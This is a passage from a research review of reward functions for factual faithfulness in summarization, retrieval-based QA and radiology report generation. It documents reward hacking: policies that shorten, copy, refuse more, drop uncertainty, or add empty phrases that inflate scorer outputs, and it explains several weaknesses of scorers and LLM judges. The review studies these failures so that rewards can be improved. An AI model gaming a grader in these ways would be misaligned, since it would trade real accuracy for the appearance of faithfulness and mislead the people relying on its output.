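Dropping a detail isn't necessarily an exploit. If the supervised model invented the manslaughter charge, a careful editor would remove it too. But the reward doesn't distinguish between removing an invented detail and removing a correct one that the classifier was unsure about. It pushes towards vagueness in both cases, because a vaguer statement is almost always at least as easy to entail as a specific one.

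With α = 0.1, a majority of raters still found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was an invented detail such as a name, number, place or role, and the classifier that supplied the reward had passed most of them. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. (A Kevin O'Malley was US ambassador to Ireland, so the model had probably reproduced a real fact inaccurately.) Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier passes such details when they fit its background knowledge, even if the article doesn't support them.

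If the classifier accepts an invented job title, this reward does not train the summarizer to remove it. To avoid confusing faithfulness with correctness, the reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) judges separately whether each sentence follows the source and whether it is correct. A true job title that is missing from the source would be "unfaithful but correct", and a summarizer's reward could then use only the faithfulness judgment.

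### Why did the smallest model collapse?

Roit and colleagues trained summarizers with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, using the same settings for each, including the stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2). The entailment rate rose for all three. Summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest model's gain came from cutting its summaries to half the length of the references.

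They suggest two reasons why larger models held up. One is that a larger policy generalizes better, so it can score well with the classifier and still write a proper summary. The other is that the supervised model used in the KL penalty was always the same size as the policy, and a larger one may assign lower probability to truncated or uninformative summaries, which would raise the penalty for producing them.

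The formula for the ideal policy gives some support to the second explanation. If two summaries have the same entailment probability, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π\* as under π₀, for any α. So when a short, vague summary and a full, accurate one score equally on entailment, the ideal policy favours whichever is more probable under the supervised model. A small model that often gets details wrong will give little probability to accurate full summaries, so the policy is more likely to score well by leaving details out.

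The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the policy and the model in the penalty grew together. Training a small policy with a large model in the penalty would separate them. Size may not be the whole cause, since Roit and colleagues also report a version of the smallest model that didn't collapse. Its summaries shortened only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens while its entailment rate rose from 52% to 80%. They had trouble keeping training stable at this size, so the choice of settings probably mattered too.

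### Claim checkers as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have mostly applied entailment rewards to answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents, using newer classifiers that check one claim or sentence at a time. MiniCheck is a widely used family of these classifiers. *CHI* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries, found that 7 of 16 summarization systems already got a perfect MiniCheck score. A model can learn little from a reward that is already perfect, because if every output in a GRPO group scores 1, all the advantages are zero.

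Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran the most thorough test of a claim checker as a reward. Their models answered questions from a few retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters found supported. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a set of ambiguous factual questions called ASQA:

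| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy reached a nearly perfect reward by copying a few words and writing little else. This model is about as large as Roit and colleagues' biggest summarizer, so size alone doesn't prevent a collapse. With the penalty, the amount of copying didn't change, but answers became shorter and refusals more than doubled. More of the supported sentences also added nothing to what the question implied, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

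The exploit differed between models. With the same penalty, Qwen3.5-9B refused 23% of questions and the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family refused 44%, averaged over five question sets. Each had refused about 5% before. Two Llama models refused no more often than before but copied more.

A weak KL penalty may be part of the problem. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so if that spread is 0.1, the KL weight of 0.04 used here acts like 0.004 on the original reward. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only shrink the gain and the shortcut together, since the ideal policy favours whatever raises the reward, however strong the penalty is. That is true of the ideal policy, but they didn't train with other weights to see how the balance between gain and shortcut changes.

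Their solution is to reward individual sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if less than half of it is copied and the passages support it but the question alone doesn't. If the checker's probability of support is p, the credit is 1 + log₂ p for p above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A sentence at 0.75 earns 0.58. Training then compares each sentence with all the others in the group, including those from other answers.

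For example, a group might contain two answers of three sentences each. The first has two well-supported sentences in the model's own words and one copied sentence. The second also has two well-supported sentences, plus an unsupported one. With ordinary GRPO, the answers get rewards of 1 and 2/3, and therefore advantages of +1 and −1. This reinforces the copied sentence and makes the second answer's two good sentences less likely. If each sentence instead gets its own credit, 1 for the good sentences and 0 for the copied and unsupported ones, the four good sentences each get an advantage of +0.71 and the other two each get −1.41.

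Two human annotators confirmed part of this improvement. Without knowing which model had written what, they checked one sentence from each model's answer to 250 questions, excluding copied sentences. They found 24.8% unsupported after training with sentence credit, compared with 33.2% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Across 75 pairs of whole answers from all four models, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, and rated the rest as ties. That difference could be chance. They preferred the trained model's answer 28 times, and 14 times the answer from the model trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty.

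Sentence credit does not reward a model for declining to answer, so the trained models also attempted most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. An automated judge usually preferred the refusals to these attempts.

### Other recent rewards and who checked them

Several teams reward a correct final answer as well as support from the source. Rewarding accuracy alone can make reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), it lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding a reward for faithful steps raised the score to 74.6. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives the accuracy reward only if the medical evidence supports the reasoning. The paper warns that a policy trained on a single reward could avoid justifying itself by retrieving too little, or make support trivial by retrieving too much.

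Papers also differ in how they score neutral statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) gives a reasoning step +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. That may suit reasoning, which needs intermediate steps, but as a reward for summaries it would be lenient towards the most common fault that Roit and colleagues found, since an invented job title is usually neutral.

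Most of these gains were measured using other models as judges. The scores in *GRACE* come from two language models. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), the same judge provides both the reward and the main faithfulness score, so the policy may have learned that judge's mistakes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) relies partly on model judges and acknowledges that it needs more extensive human evaluation.

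An exception is *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), which trained Llama-3-8B on synthetic tasks with checkable answers and had three PhD students compare 90 of its longer outputs, including 30 summaries, with those of the original model. The students found fewer unsupported claims in the trained model's outputs and no loss of quality. This is stronger evidence for faithfulness training in general than for entailment rewards, because the synthetic tasks don't need an entailment classifier.

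Training models to imitate reference summaries taught them to invent details in medical summarization, as it did on XSum. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), supervised training of a Llama model on summaries written by clinicians raised the number of hallucinations from about 29 to 57. Training the same model on preference pairs built with a hallucination detector reduced the number to 15.

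## Do question-answering and fact-matching rewards work better?

Question-answering and fact-matching rewards have both produced text that people preferred to the output of supervised models. But nearly all of these gains came from mixing the reward with ROUGE, BERTScore or reference texts. None of the experiments trained the same model on an entailment reward alone for comparison. When a 2025 experiment rewarded a radiology model only for matching extracted facts, the model learned to write very short reports.

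### How questions become a score

Take a three-sentence article: "A storm closed the old bridge in Marlow on Monday. Engineers found two cracked beams. Repairs will take six weeks." A system summarizes it as "A storm closed the old bridge in Marlow on Tuesday." A question-answering scorer then works in four steps:

1. It picks answer phrases from the summary, usually names and noun phrases. Here they are "a storm", "the old bridge", "Marlow" and "Tuesday".
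2. A language model writes a question for each phrase, such as "When did the storm close the bridge?"
3. A second model answers the questions from the article. Its answer to this one is "Monday".
4. The scorer compares the answers, usually by the F1 of their shared words, and averages the results.

Three of the four answers match, so the score is 0.75. The score measures precision because every question comes from something the summary states, so leaving out the beams and the repairs does not lower it.

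Drawing questions from the article and answering them from the summary measures recall instead. With the answer phrases "a storm", "the old bridge", "Marlow", "Monday", "two" and "six weeks", the summary yields three right answers out of six and scores 0.50. Adding an invented sentence wouldn't lower this score, since no question would cover it.

The main scorers differ in which way they ask and how they compare:

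- QAGS, from Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, draws questions from the summary and answers each one from both texts.
- FEQA also starts from the summary. As *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) explains, it masks each name and noun phrase in turn and uses a language model to generate the question.
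- QuestEval draws questions from both texts and combines precision with recall.
- Q² checks a dialogue response against the document behind it, and compares answers with an entailment classifier so that different wordings can match.

### Rewarding answers to questions about the article

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom and colleagues (2019) based a reward on recall questions. They blanked out names in the article's sentences and had a BERT model find the missing names in the summary. They scored the answers by F1 and by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the right answer. Neither score needs a reference summary.

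They first checked these scores against the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Confidence correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. The three rated systems included the one that wrote fragments, so some of the correlation may come from recognizing its broken text.

A regression on the same ratings then set the weights of the reward:

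reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × answer F1

Another run gave the three terms equal weights. In three more runs, half of the training texts had no reference summary, so only the two question-answering terms applied to that half. The texts without a reference summary were Reddit posts, or articles from the CNN/DailyMail validation or test set. Three people rated summaries of 50 test articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

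| Reward | ROUGE-L | Answer F1 | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted, half Reddit posts | 37.88 | 15.75 | 41.54 | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted, half validation articles | 38.23 | 16.16 | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
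| Fitted, half test articles | 37.96 | 16.17 | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Reference summaries | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

People found the summaries from every question-answering run more relevant than the supervised model's, but they didn't find any run's summaries more readable. Training on the ROUGE reward produced summaries that scored badly for relevance and readability, and they answered fewer questions than before.

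The contrast with ROUGE probably overstates the benefit of the question-answering reward, though. The question-answering runs gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0.5, whereas the ROUGE run apparently followed Paulus and colleagues, who gave it 0.0016. Scialom and colleagues take their lower γ as a sign that their reward doesn't need the likelihood loss to keep summaries readable, but in their formula a lower γ gives that loss more weight. A likelihood loss weighted this heavily pulls summaries strongly towards the references, so the text would stay readable with many rewards.

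Nobody trained a model on the question-answering terms alone. The closest test is the runs in which half of the texts had no reference, and so no likelihood loss. Readability fell from 6.96 to 6.60 when those texts were Reddit posts and to 6.40 when they were validation articles. It barely fell when they were test articles, but that model had trained on the same articles it then summarized. A news service would have to retrain on each day's articles to get the same benefit.

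The raters weren't asked whether the summaries were true, and a recall reward gives a policy little reason to avoid inventing things.

### Could readers answer the questions?

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, tested this with people. Their system highlights words and short phrases in an article, so it can't invent a name, though it can produce broken text. For K questions, the main part of the reward is

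(1/K) Σₖ log P(correct answer to question k | summary)

The questions are sentences from the reference summary with one word blanked out. Three more terms reward shared words with the reference, penalize frequent switching between selected and skipped words, and keep the summary near 15% of the article's length.

A question-answering reward depends much more on what the summary contains when the blanks are names than when they are main verbs. With no text to consult, the answering model correctly guessed 34.9% of missing main verbs but only 15.8% of missing names. Given an ideal set of extracted words, it got 44.9% of the verbs and 54.0% of the names right.

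Crowd workers then answered similar questions, with the article on screen and a summary to help them.

| Summary | Correct answers | Informativeness (1 to 5) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 87.3% | 4.23 | 69.5 |
| Question-answering reward | 62.3% | 2.14 | 95.0 |
| Same extractor, supervised only | 53.7% | 1.76 | 87.9 |
| See and colleagues' copying model | 52.3% | 2.14 | 100.9 |

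The reward improved the extractor on both measures of quality. But workers rated its summaries no more informative than those of the copying model, which had ordinary supervised training. The extractor's 10-point lead over that model in correct answers is also uncertain, because the 80 articles were divided among the four conditions. Each accuracy figure is based on about 20 articles, and some sets may have been easier than others.

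### An unstable policy and a fix that used references

Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, wanted to train on precision questions but found QAGS too slow. Their replacement, QUALS, uses one language model to write question-answer pairs from the summary. It then measures how probable the same model finds each pair when it reads the article instead:

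QUALS = (1/M) Σ [ℓ(pair | article) − ℓ(pair | summary)]

Here M is the number of pairs and ℓ is the average log probability per token. In one example, a summary gave an AirAsia crash the flight number 4U 9525, which belonged to a Germanwings plane. The pair about the flight number scored −2.615 and the pair about the airline scored −0.054. Their average is −1.33, and the low score for the flight number identifies it as the invented detail.

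Nan and colleagues first used this score as a REINFORCE reward for BART, starting from a supervised model. After a few hundred updates, the summaries were unintelligible and the scorer could no longer write meaningful questions about them. The reward failed along with the text, so this looks like unstable training, as in Parnell and colleagues' collapsed runs, rather than an exploit. Nan and colleagues mention no KL penalty or mixed loss for this run, either of which might have helped.

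They switched to a contrastive loss:

L = − log p(good summary) − log(1 − p(bad summary))

The good summaries were references with high QUALS scores, and the bad ones were the model's own lowest-scoring summaries of the same articles. Using references kept training stable, but the method had to discard most of the data. On XSum, only 6,492 of 203,540 examples had both a good enough reference and a bad enough output.

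The QAGS score rose from 29.8 to 34.4 on XSum and from 82.8 to 84.8 on CNN/DailyMail. Training on the good references alone, without the bad summaries, gave about half of each gain, so much of the benefit came from choosing better references. Scores from FactCC, a classifier that checks claims against the article, also rose on CNN/DailyMail (68.3 to 72.8) but fell on XSum (23.6 to 22.4). Nan and colleagues argue that FactCC is unreliable on XSum's heavily reworded summaries.

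Annotators compared the new summaries with the supervised model's on 100 articles from each dataset. On XSum, they judged the new summary more factual for 18 articles and less factual for 9. On CNN/DailyMail, the split was 18 to 7, and the remaining articles in both datasets were ties. The XSum result could be chance, but the combined 36 to 16 probably isn't. Annotators also found the new summaries more informative, by 22 to 9 on XSum and 42 to 22 on CNN/DailyMail, so the model hadn't become more factual by saying less.

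The trained model still made an error that the questions can miss. An article reported 705 leaked emails and passwords, but the model wrote "more than 705". A question about how many were leaked gets the answer "705" from both texts.

### Matching findings in radiology reports

To compute a fact-matching reward, a program extracts facts from the output and the reference and counts how many agree, without using questions. Chest X-ray reports suit this method because the list of possible findings is fairly short.

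Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained a model to condense a radiologist's detailed findings into a brief conclusion. A rule-based program called CheXpert marks whether a text reports each of m conditions, such as pneumonia. If vᵢ is the mark for the reference and v̂ᵢ the mark for the output, the reward is

s = (number of conditions with v̂ᵢ = vᵢ) ÷ m

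This catches errors that ROUGE misses. Against a reference that reports a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), an output that denies it scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.44. But most patients have few of the conditions, and an output that reports none still scores 0.9 for a patient who has one of ten.

All runs included a likelihood loss. These are the results on reports from Stanford's hospital, where factual F1 is averaged over conditions and so gives no credit for always reporting that a condition is absent:

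| Reward | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Matched facts | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

Training on ROUGE alone gained 7.3 points, compared with 10 for the factual reward. Radiologists describe the same finding in similar words, so word overlap is a better measure of content in radiology than in news. The model trained with both rewards wrote the bland negative "no significant interval change" in 24% of its outputs, compared with 34% for the supervised model, despite fears that it would use such phrases more.

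Two radiologists ranked the summaries of 50 reports without knowing their origin. They judged the model with both rewards more correct than the supervised one in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. They also preferred its overall quality, by 48% to 28%, but found the supervised model more fluent, by 33% to 7%. They didn't see summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone, so their preference may have come from the ROUGE reward rather than the fact-matching one.

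In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), Miura, Zhang and colleagues generated reports directly from X-ray images. Their first reward is an F1 score for the overlap between medical terms in the output and the reference. Its obvious weakness is that "pneumothorax" matches "no pneumothorax". The second version adds an entailment classifier, which compares the sentence containing each term with the most similar sentence in the other report. A shared term counts only if the two sentences don't contradict each other. A term that isn't shared also counts if the other report's sentence entails the one containing it.

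They gave each of these rewards a weight of 0.495, BERTScore another 0.495 and the likelihood loss 0.01. A separate program, CheXbert, then checked the reports for five conditions:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 76.5 |
| BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
| BERTScore and shared terms | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
| BERTScore and entailment-checked terms | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 77.1 |

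Rewarding shared terms made the model report more of the diseases present, but also more false positives. The entailment check reduced the false positives but made the model miss some diseases, so F1 stayed the same. BERTScore alone had already produced 10 of the 12 points gained in F1.

Radiologists compared only the BERTScore model, not the models trained on matched terms, with an earlier system. They found the BERTScore model's output closer to the reference in 36.5% of cases and the earlier system's closer in 12.0%.

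Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, designed rewards that distinguish present observations from absent ones when comparing a generated report with the reference. They used RadGraph, a dataset of reports in which radiologists marked every body part and observation, and a model trained on it. Each observation is labeled present, absent or uncertain. Their best reward is the F1 score over triples, each consisting of a term, its label and whether it is linked to another term, as "effusion" is to "left lung".

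The CheXbert F1 rose from 44.8 to 62.2 with the same weights for BERTScore and the likelihood loss that Miura and colleagues used. With a stricter reward, which also required the right link to the right term, the F1 reached only 51.4. Only a fifth of that model's links were correct, so partly right findings mostly went unrewarded. On average, two radiologists preferred the reports from the model trained with the best reward to those from Miura and colleagues' entailment-checked model.

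The training also removed nearly all expressions of uncertainty from the best model's output. For 30% of the terms that the references marked as uncertain, the model wrote that the finding was definitely present or absent. This is a serious fault in medicine, but it is hard to see in an average F1 score because uncertain findings are rare.

### Exploits observed and predicted

Delbrouck and colleagues warned that a model trained on matched terms alone would drop grammar and write strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary". They added BERTScore to prevent this but reported no run without it, so in 2022 their warning was only a prediction.

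Later work confirmed part of it. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows two candidate reports, and the less readable and less clinically useful one gets the higher RadGraph score. Training a model on RadGraph raised its RadGraph score, but it did worse on the other measures than a model trained on BLEU. This shows that RadGraph gives high scores to some incoherent text, but not that a trained policy ended up writing mostly keyword lists.

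*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a different exploit. When GRPO training used RadGraph F1 as the reward, only RadGraph F1 improved and the reports became very short. Rewards based on BERTScore, GLEU (a relative of BLEU) or RadCliQ (a composite score for radiology reports) improved every measure. The break-even rule for F1 may explain the short reports. At a score of 0.3, adding a finding raises the expected score only if it has more than a 15% chance of matching, and a detailed finding must match in both term and label.

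The likely exploits of question-answering rewards are still mostly predictions. A policy could pack a summary with names and other short answers. The string "storm, old bridge, Marlow, Monday, two, six weeks" could answer all six questions about the example article if the answering model just picks a phrase of the right type. Scialom and colleagues expect that model to need natural text, which would limit this exploit, but they didn't test it on lists. A policy could also copy the sentences that contain the answers, since these share the most words with the questions. With precision questions, it could instead leave out most names and noun phrases, so that few questions can be generated from the summary.

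### Cost and accumulated errors

An entailment classifier can take the article and summary together as input and return one number. In Nan and colleagues' setup, QAGS generated about 30 questions per summary and answered each one twice. Scoring 11,490 summaries took 93.6 hours on one GPU, or 29 seconds each. At that speed, scoring a GRPO group of 64 summaries would take half an hour, and scoring six summaries for every CNN/DailyMail training article would take 584 days. QUALS was about 55 times faster, at roughly half a second per summary.

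Each step can also add errors. If choosing a phrase, writing the question and answering it each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed for only 73% of questions. Even when they do, comparing "bridge" with "old bridge" gives an F1 of 0.67, although both answers are correct. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove a consistent error, such as an answering model always returning a phrase even when the text doesn't contain an answer.

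In return, the questions show which detail failed, unlike a single entailment probability. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, found that results depended heavily on how the scorer writes questions and whether it recognizes unanswerable ones. Their tuned question-answering scorer beat the best entailment scorer on a standard benchmark of factual consistency, and combining the two kinds of scorer did better still.

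## What besides factual accuracy do the consistency scorers respond to?

Consistency scores also depend on how closely an output's wording follows the source, and several scorers give high scores to sentences with no content. Newer scorers are less sensitive to harmless rewording, but they still miss many errors in text that stays close to the source. A scorer with these faults can match human judgments well on ordinary summaries and still be a bad reward for training.

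*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a trained scorer can come to favor bad text. The people who labeled its training data may have repeated the same mistake. An irrelevant feature may happen to accompany good text in that data. Or the policy may write text unlike anything in the data, for which the score is more or less arbitrary.

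### Errors in the labels

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku puzzles to demonstrate the effect of labeling mistakes, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The policy received the first part of a valid grid and filled in the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid. They trained the classifier on a million grids, half labeled valid and half labeled invalid, but 500 of the grids labeled valid were invalid. All 500 ended in a 7, and no other grid in the data did.

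The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids but accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. This flaw barely affected its test accuracy because the test contained hardly any such grids, and those presumably had the same wrong label. Soon after reinforcement learning began, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained with ordinary supervised learning on the same examples, including the mistakes, got 74.7% right.

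Pang and colleagues planted this flaw and chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, a choice that does little to prevent exploitation. The experiment is evidence that a tiny flaw can be enough to cause exploitation, but it doesn't measure how common such flaws are.

Real labels contain far more mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabeled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases reduced the number of CNN/DailyMail summaries labeled unsupported from 47 to 21. Scattered mistakes are harder to exploit than 500 that share a last digit, since a policy needs a feature it can reproduce. But they make it harder to choose a scorer. Cleaning up the benchmark moved the claim checker MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models.

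### Copied wording

In one of Pang and colleagues' translation experiments, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. A policy trained on a word-by-word reward learned from the experts' marks put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. The obvious equivalent in summarization is copying. A summary that copies long passages is usually faithful, so a scorer can do well by detecting copying without checking any facts.

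In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested two entailment scorers, FactCC and DAE, by comparing them with two simple measures of copying. DAE checks whether the source supports the grammatical relations between a summary's words. The copying measures were coverage, the share of the summary's words that appear in the article, and density, the typical length of the copied passages. The study used existing human ratings of faithfulness for CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems.

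| Score | Correlation with people | Correlation with density | System pairs ranked correctly | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | – | – | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | similar to DAE | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Scorer trained to ignore density | – | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

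Density agreed with people about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. Human ratings are noisy and density is not, so even a good scorer might correlate more strongly with density than with people. Still, we can estimate how much of DAE's agreement with people remains when density is held fixed. If density's own correlation with people is also 0.38, the partial correlation is

(0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) ÷ √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)) = 0.15

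Comparing whole systems averages out most of the noise. Over all pairs of systems, both scorers gave the more faithful one the higher score about 80% of the time. Durmus and colleagues then looked only at systems that copied relatively little and had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5. In this group, the scorers did worse than chance. Density, which measures copying, also did worse than chance, so the system that copied more was usually less faithful, and the scorers still tended to give it the higher score. The human ratings in this group are close together, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

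Durmus and colleagues also trained a scorer with a second output that predicts density. They reversed that output's gradient so that the network would lose information about density. The reversal raised the share of difficult pairs ranked correctly from 27.7% to 59.2%, which is still only modestly better than chance.

Dialogue scorers had similar problems with length and fluency. On PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, the response-quality scorer USL-H correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings and 0.51 with response length. On another set, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with people better than any of the trained scorers did. In judging whether a Wikipedia passage supported the response, an entailment scorer correlated at 0.37 with people's ratings and 0.51 with density.

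Newer scorers are still biased towards copied wording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) retested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, grouping claims by the share of their word pairs that appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, the scorers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims worded very differently from the source. A reward with this bias favors copying over an equally accurate paraphrase.

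### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

A policy can also produce text outside the range its scorer was trained on. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summarizer with a faithfulness classifier whose training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the resulting summaries had two tokens or fewer.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for such gaps without training a policy. They paired summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source with minimally corrected versions. A good scorer should give the corrected version a higher score, and its scores should barely change after harmless edits, such as a paraphrase or an added source sentence unrelated to the summary's errors.

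They also looked for word pairs that were especially common in high-scoring summaries, and from these chose the phrase "the document discusses". The phrase isn't a complete sentence, so adding it to a summary shouldn't raise the score.

| Scorer | Type | Rises after a correction | Raised by an irrelevant source sentence | Raised by the empty phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | question answering | no | no | no |
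| SummaC-Conv | entailment, sentence by sentence | no | yes | yes |
| UniEval | trained to answer yes-or-no questions about quality | yes | yes | yes |
| AlignScore | trained on several text-matching tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| MiniCheck | trained on synthetic factual errors | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted language model | yes | no | barely |

The additions didn't inflate QuestEval's scores, but it didn't detect corrections either, so only GPT-4o-mini passed every test. Adding the phrase raised average scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on the four scorers it affected, about as much as a real correction typically did. That increase was often larger than the score gap between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones.

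MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the unsupported claim that water exhibits "structural memory", 0.98 to the empty phrase alone, and 0.49 to the two together, which is the average of the separate scores. UniEval's scores also fit an average: 0.48 for a claim, 0.99 for a similar phrase, and 0.74 for both. So the scorers give high scores to phrases that state nothing, and averaging over sentences lets such a phrase offset a false claim. Using the lowest sentence score instead would prevent the offsetting, but a policy could still score well by writing only the empty phrase.

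Averaging also explains some, but not all, of the effect of adding irrelevant source sentences. If one of two sentences is false, adding a true one raises the share of supported sentences from 1/2 to 2/3, while correcting the false one raises it to 1. Yet in many cases the addition raised the score at least as much as a correction.

Some newer scorers are less affected by edits that preserve a summary's meaning. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, made seven kinds of these edits to summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, much larger than the version Ramprasad and Wallace used, changed very little. AlignScore and a simpler version of SummaC were unreliable.

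Negation remained a problem for both MiniCheck and UniEval. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, MiniCheck and UniEval scores often fell when a sentence saying someone "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day was reworded to say they "did not realize" it was not on that day. Mujahid and colleagues didn't test empty phrases, so we don't know whether the larger MiniCheck would also accept them.

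### Language models as judges

Although GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests, it relied partly on its own knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles with false statements planted in them, along with two summaries, one that agreed with the altered article and one that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. Roit and colleagues suspected the same fault in their entailment classifier, which accepted invented job titles.

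Judges are also fairly imprecise about how many errors a text contains. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took 100 questions and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from an accurate paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. A perfect scorer's ratings would correlate with the level of error at close to −1. The correlations were between −0.62 and −0.74 for six open-weight models that judged whole answers, and between −0.82 and −0.87 for systems that split an answer into claims and checked each one against the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation improved from −0.74 to −0.83 when it only split the answer and an entailment model checked the claims.

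Checking claims separately misses errors in how they fit together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading accounts from true statements by changing the order of events. For example, if a woman's partner was violent and she later went out with another man, an account could put the outing first, so that it seemed to provoke the violence. They measured how often each scorer ranked an accurate summary above a misleading one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini got 64.2% when it read the whole text, the best result of any scorer, but only 50.5% when it checked the facts one at a time.

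Some cues that affect language-model judges have nothing to do with content. When *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached different authors and dates to the same answers, judges changed their verdicts, GPT-4o more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often don't mention these cues when they explain their decisions. Earlier work reviewed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges prefer longer and more eloquent answers and, unlike people, penalize expressions of uncertainty. A policy could exploit the bias against uncertainty by stating doubtful claims confidently. But many of these studies asked which answer was better, so the biases may be weaker when a judge only checks a text against its source.

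The judges in these experiments are mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger ones may have fewer of these faults, but they may be impractical as rewards. Seo and colleagues compared 13 models and found that OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate when its prompt included worked examples, while the small checker MiniCheck lagged on claims that required complex reasoning. They still consider small checkers necessary for training, because using a large model to score every output would cost too much.

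### Searching for the highest-scoring text

Another way to find a scorer's faults is to look for the text it scores highest. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that any scorer that needs only the source and the output can also be used to generate text, by searching for the highest-scoring output for each source.

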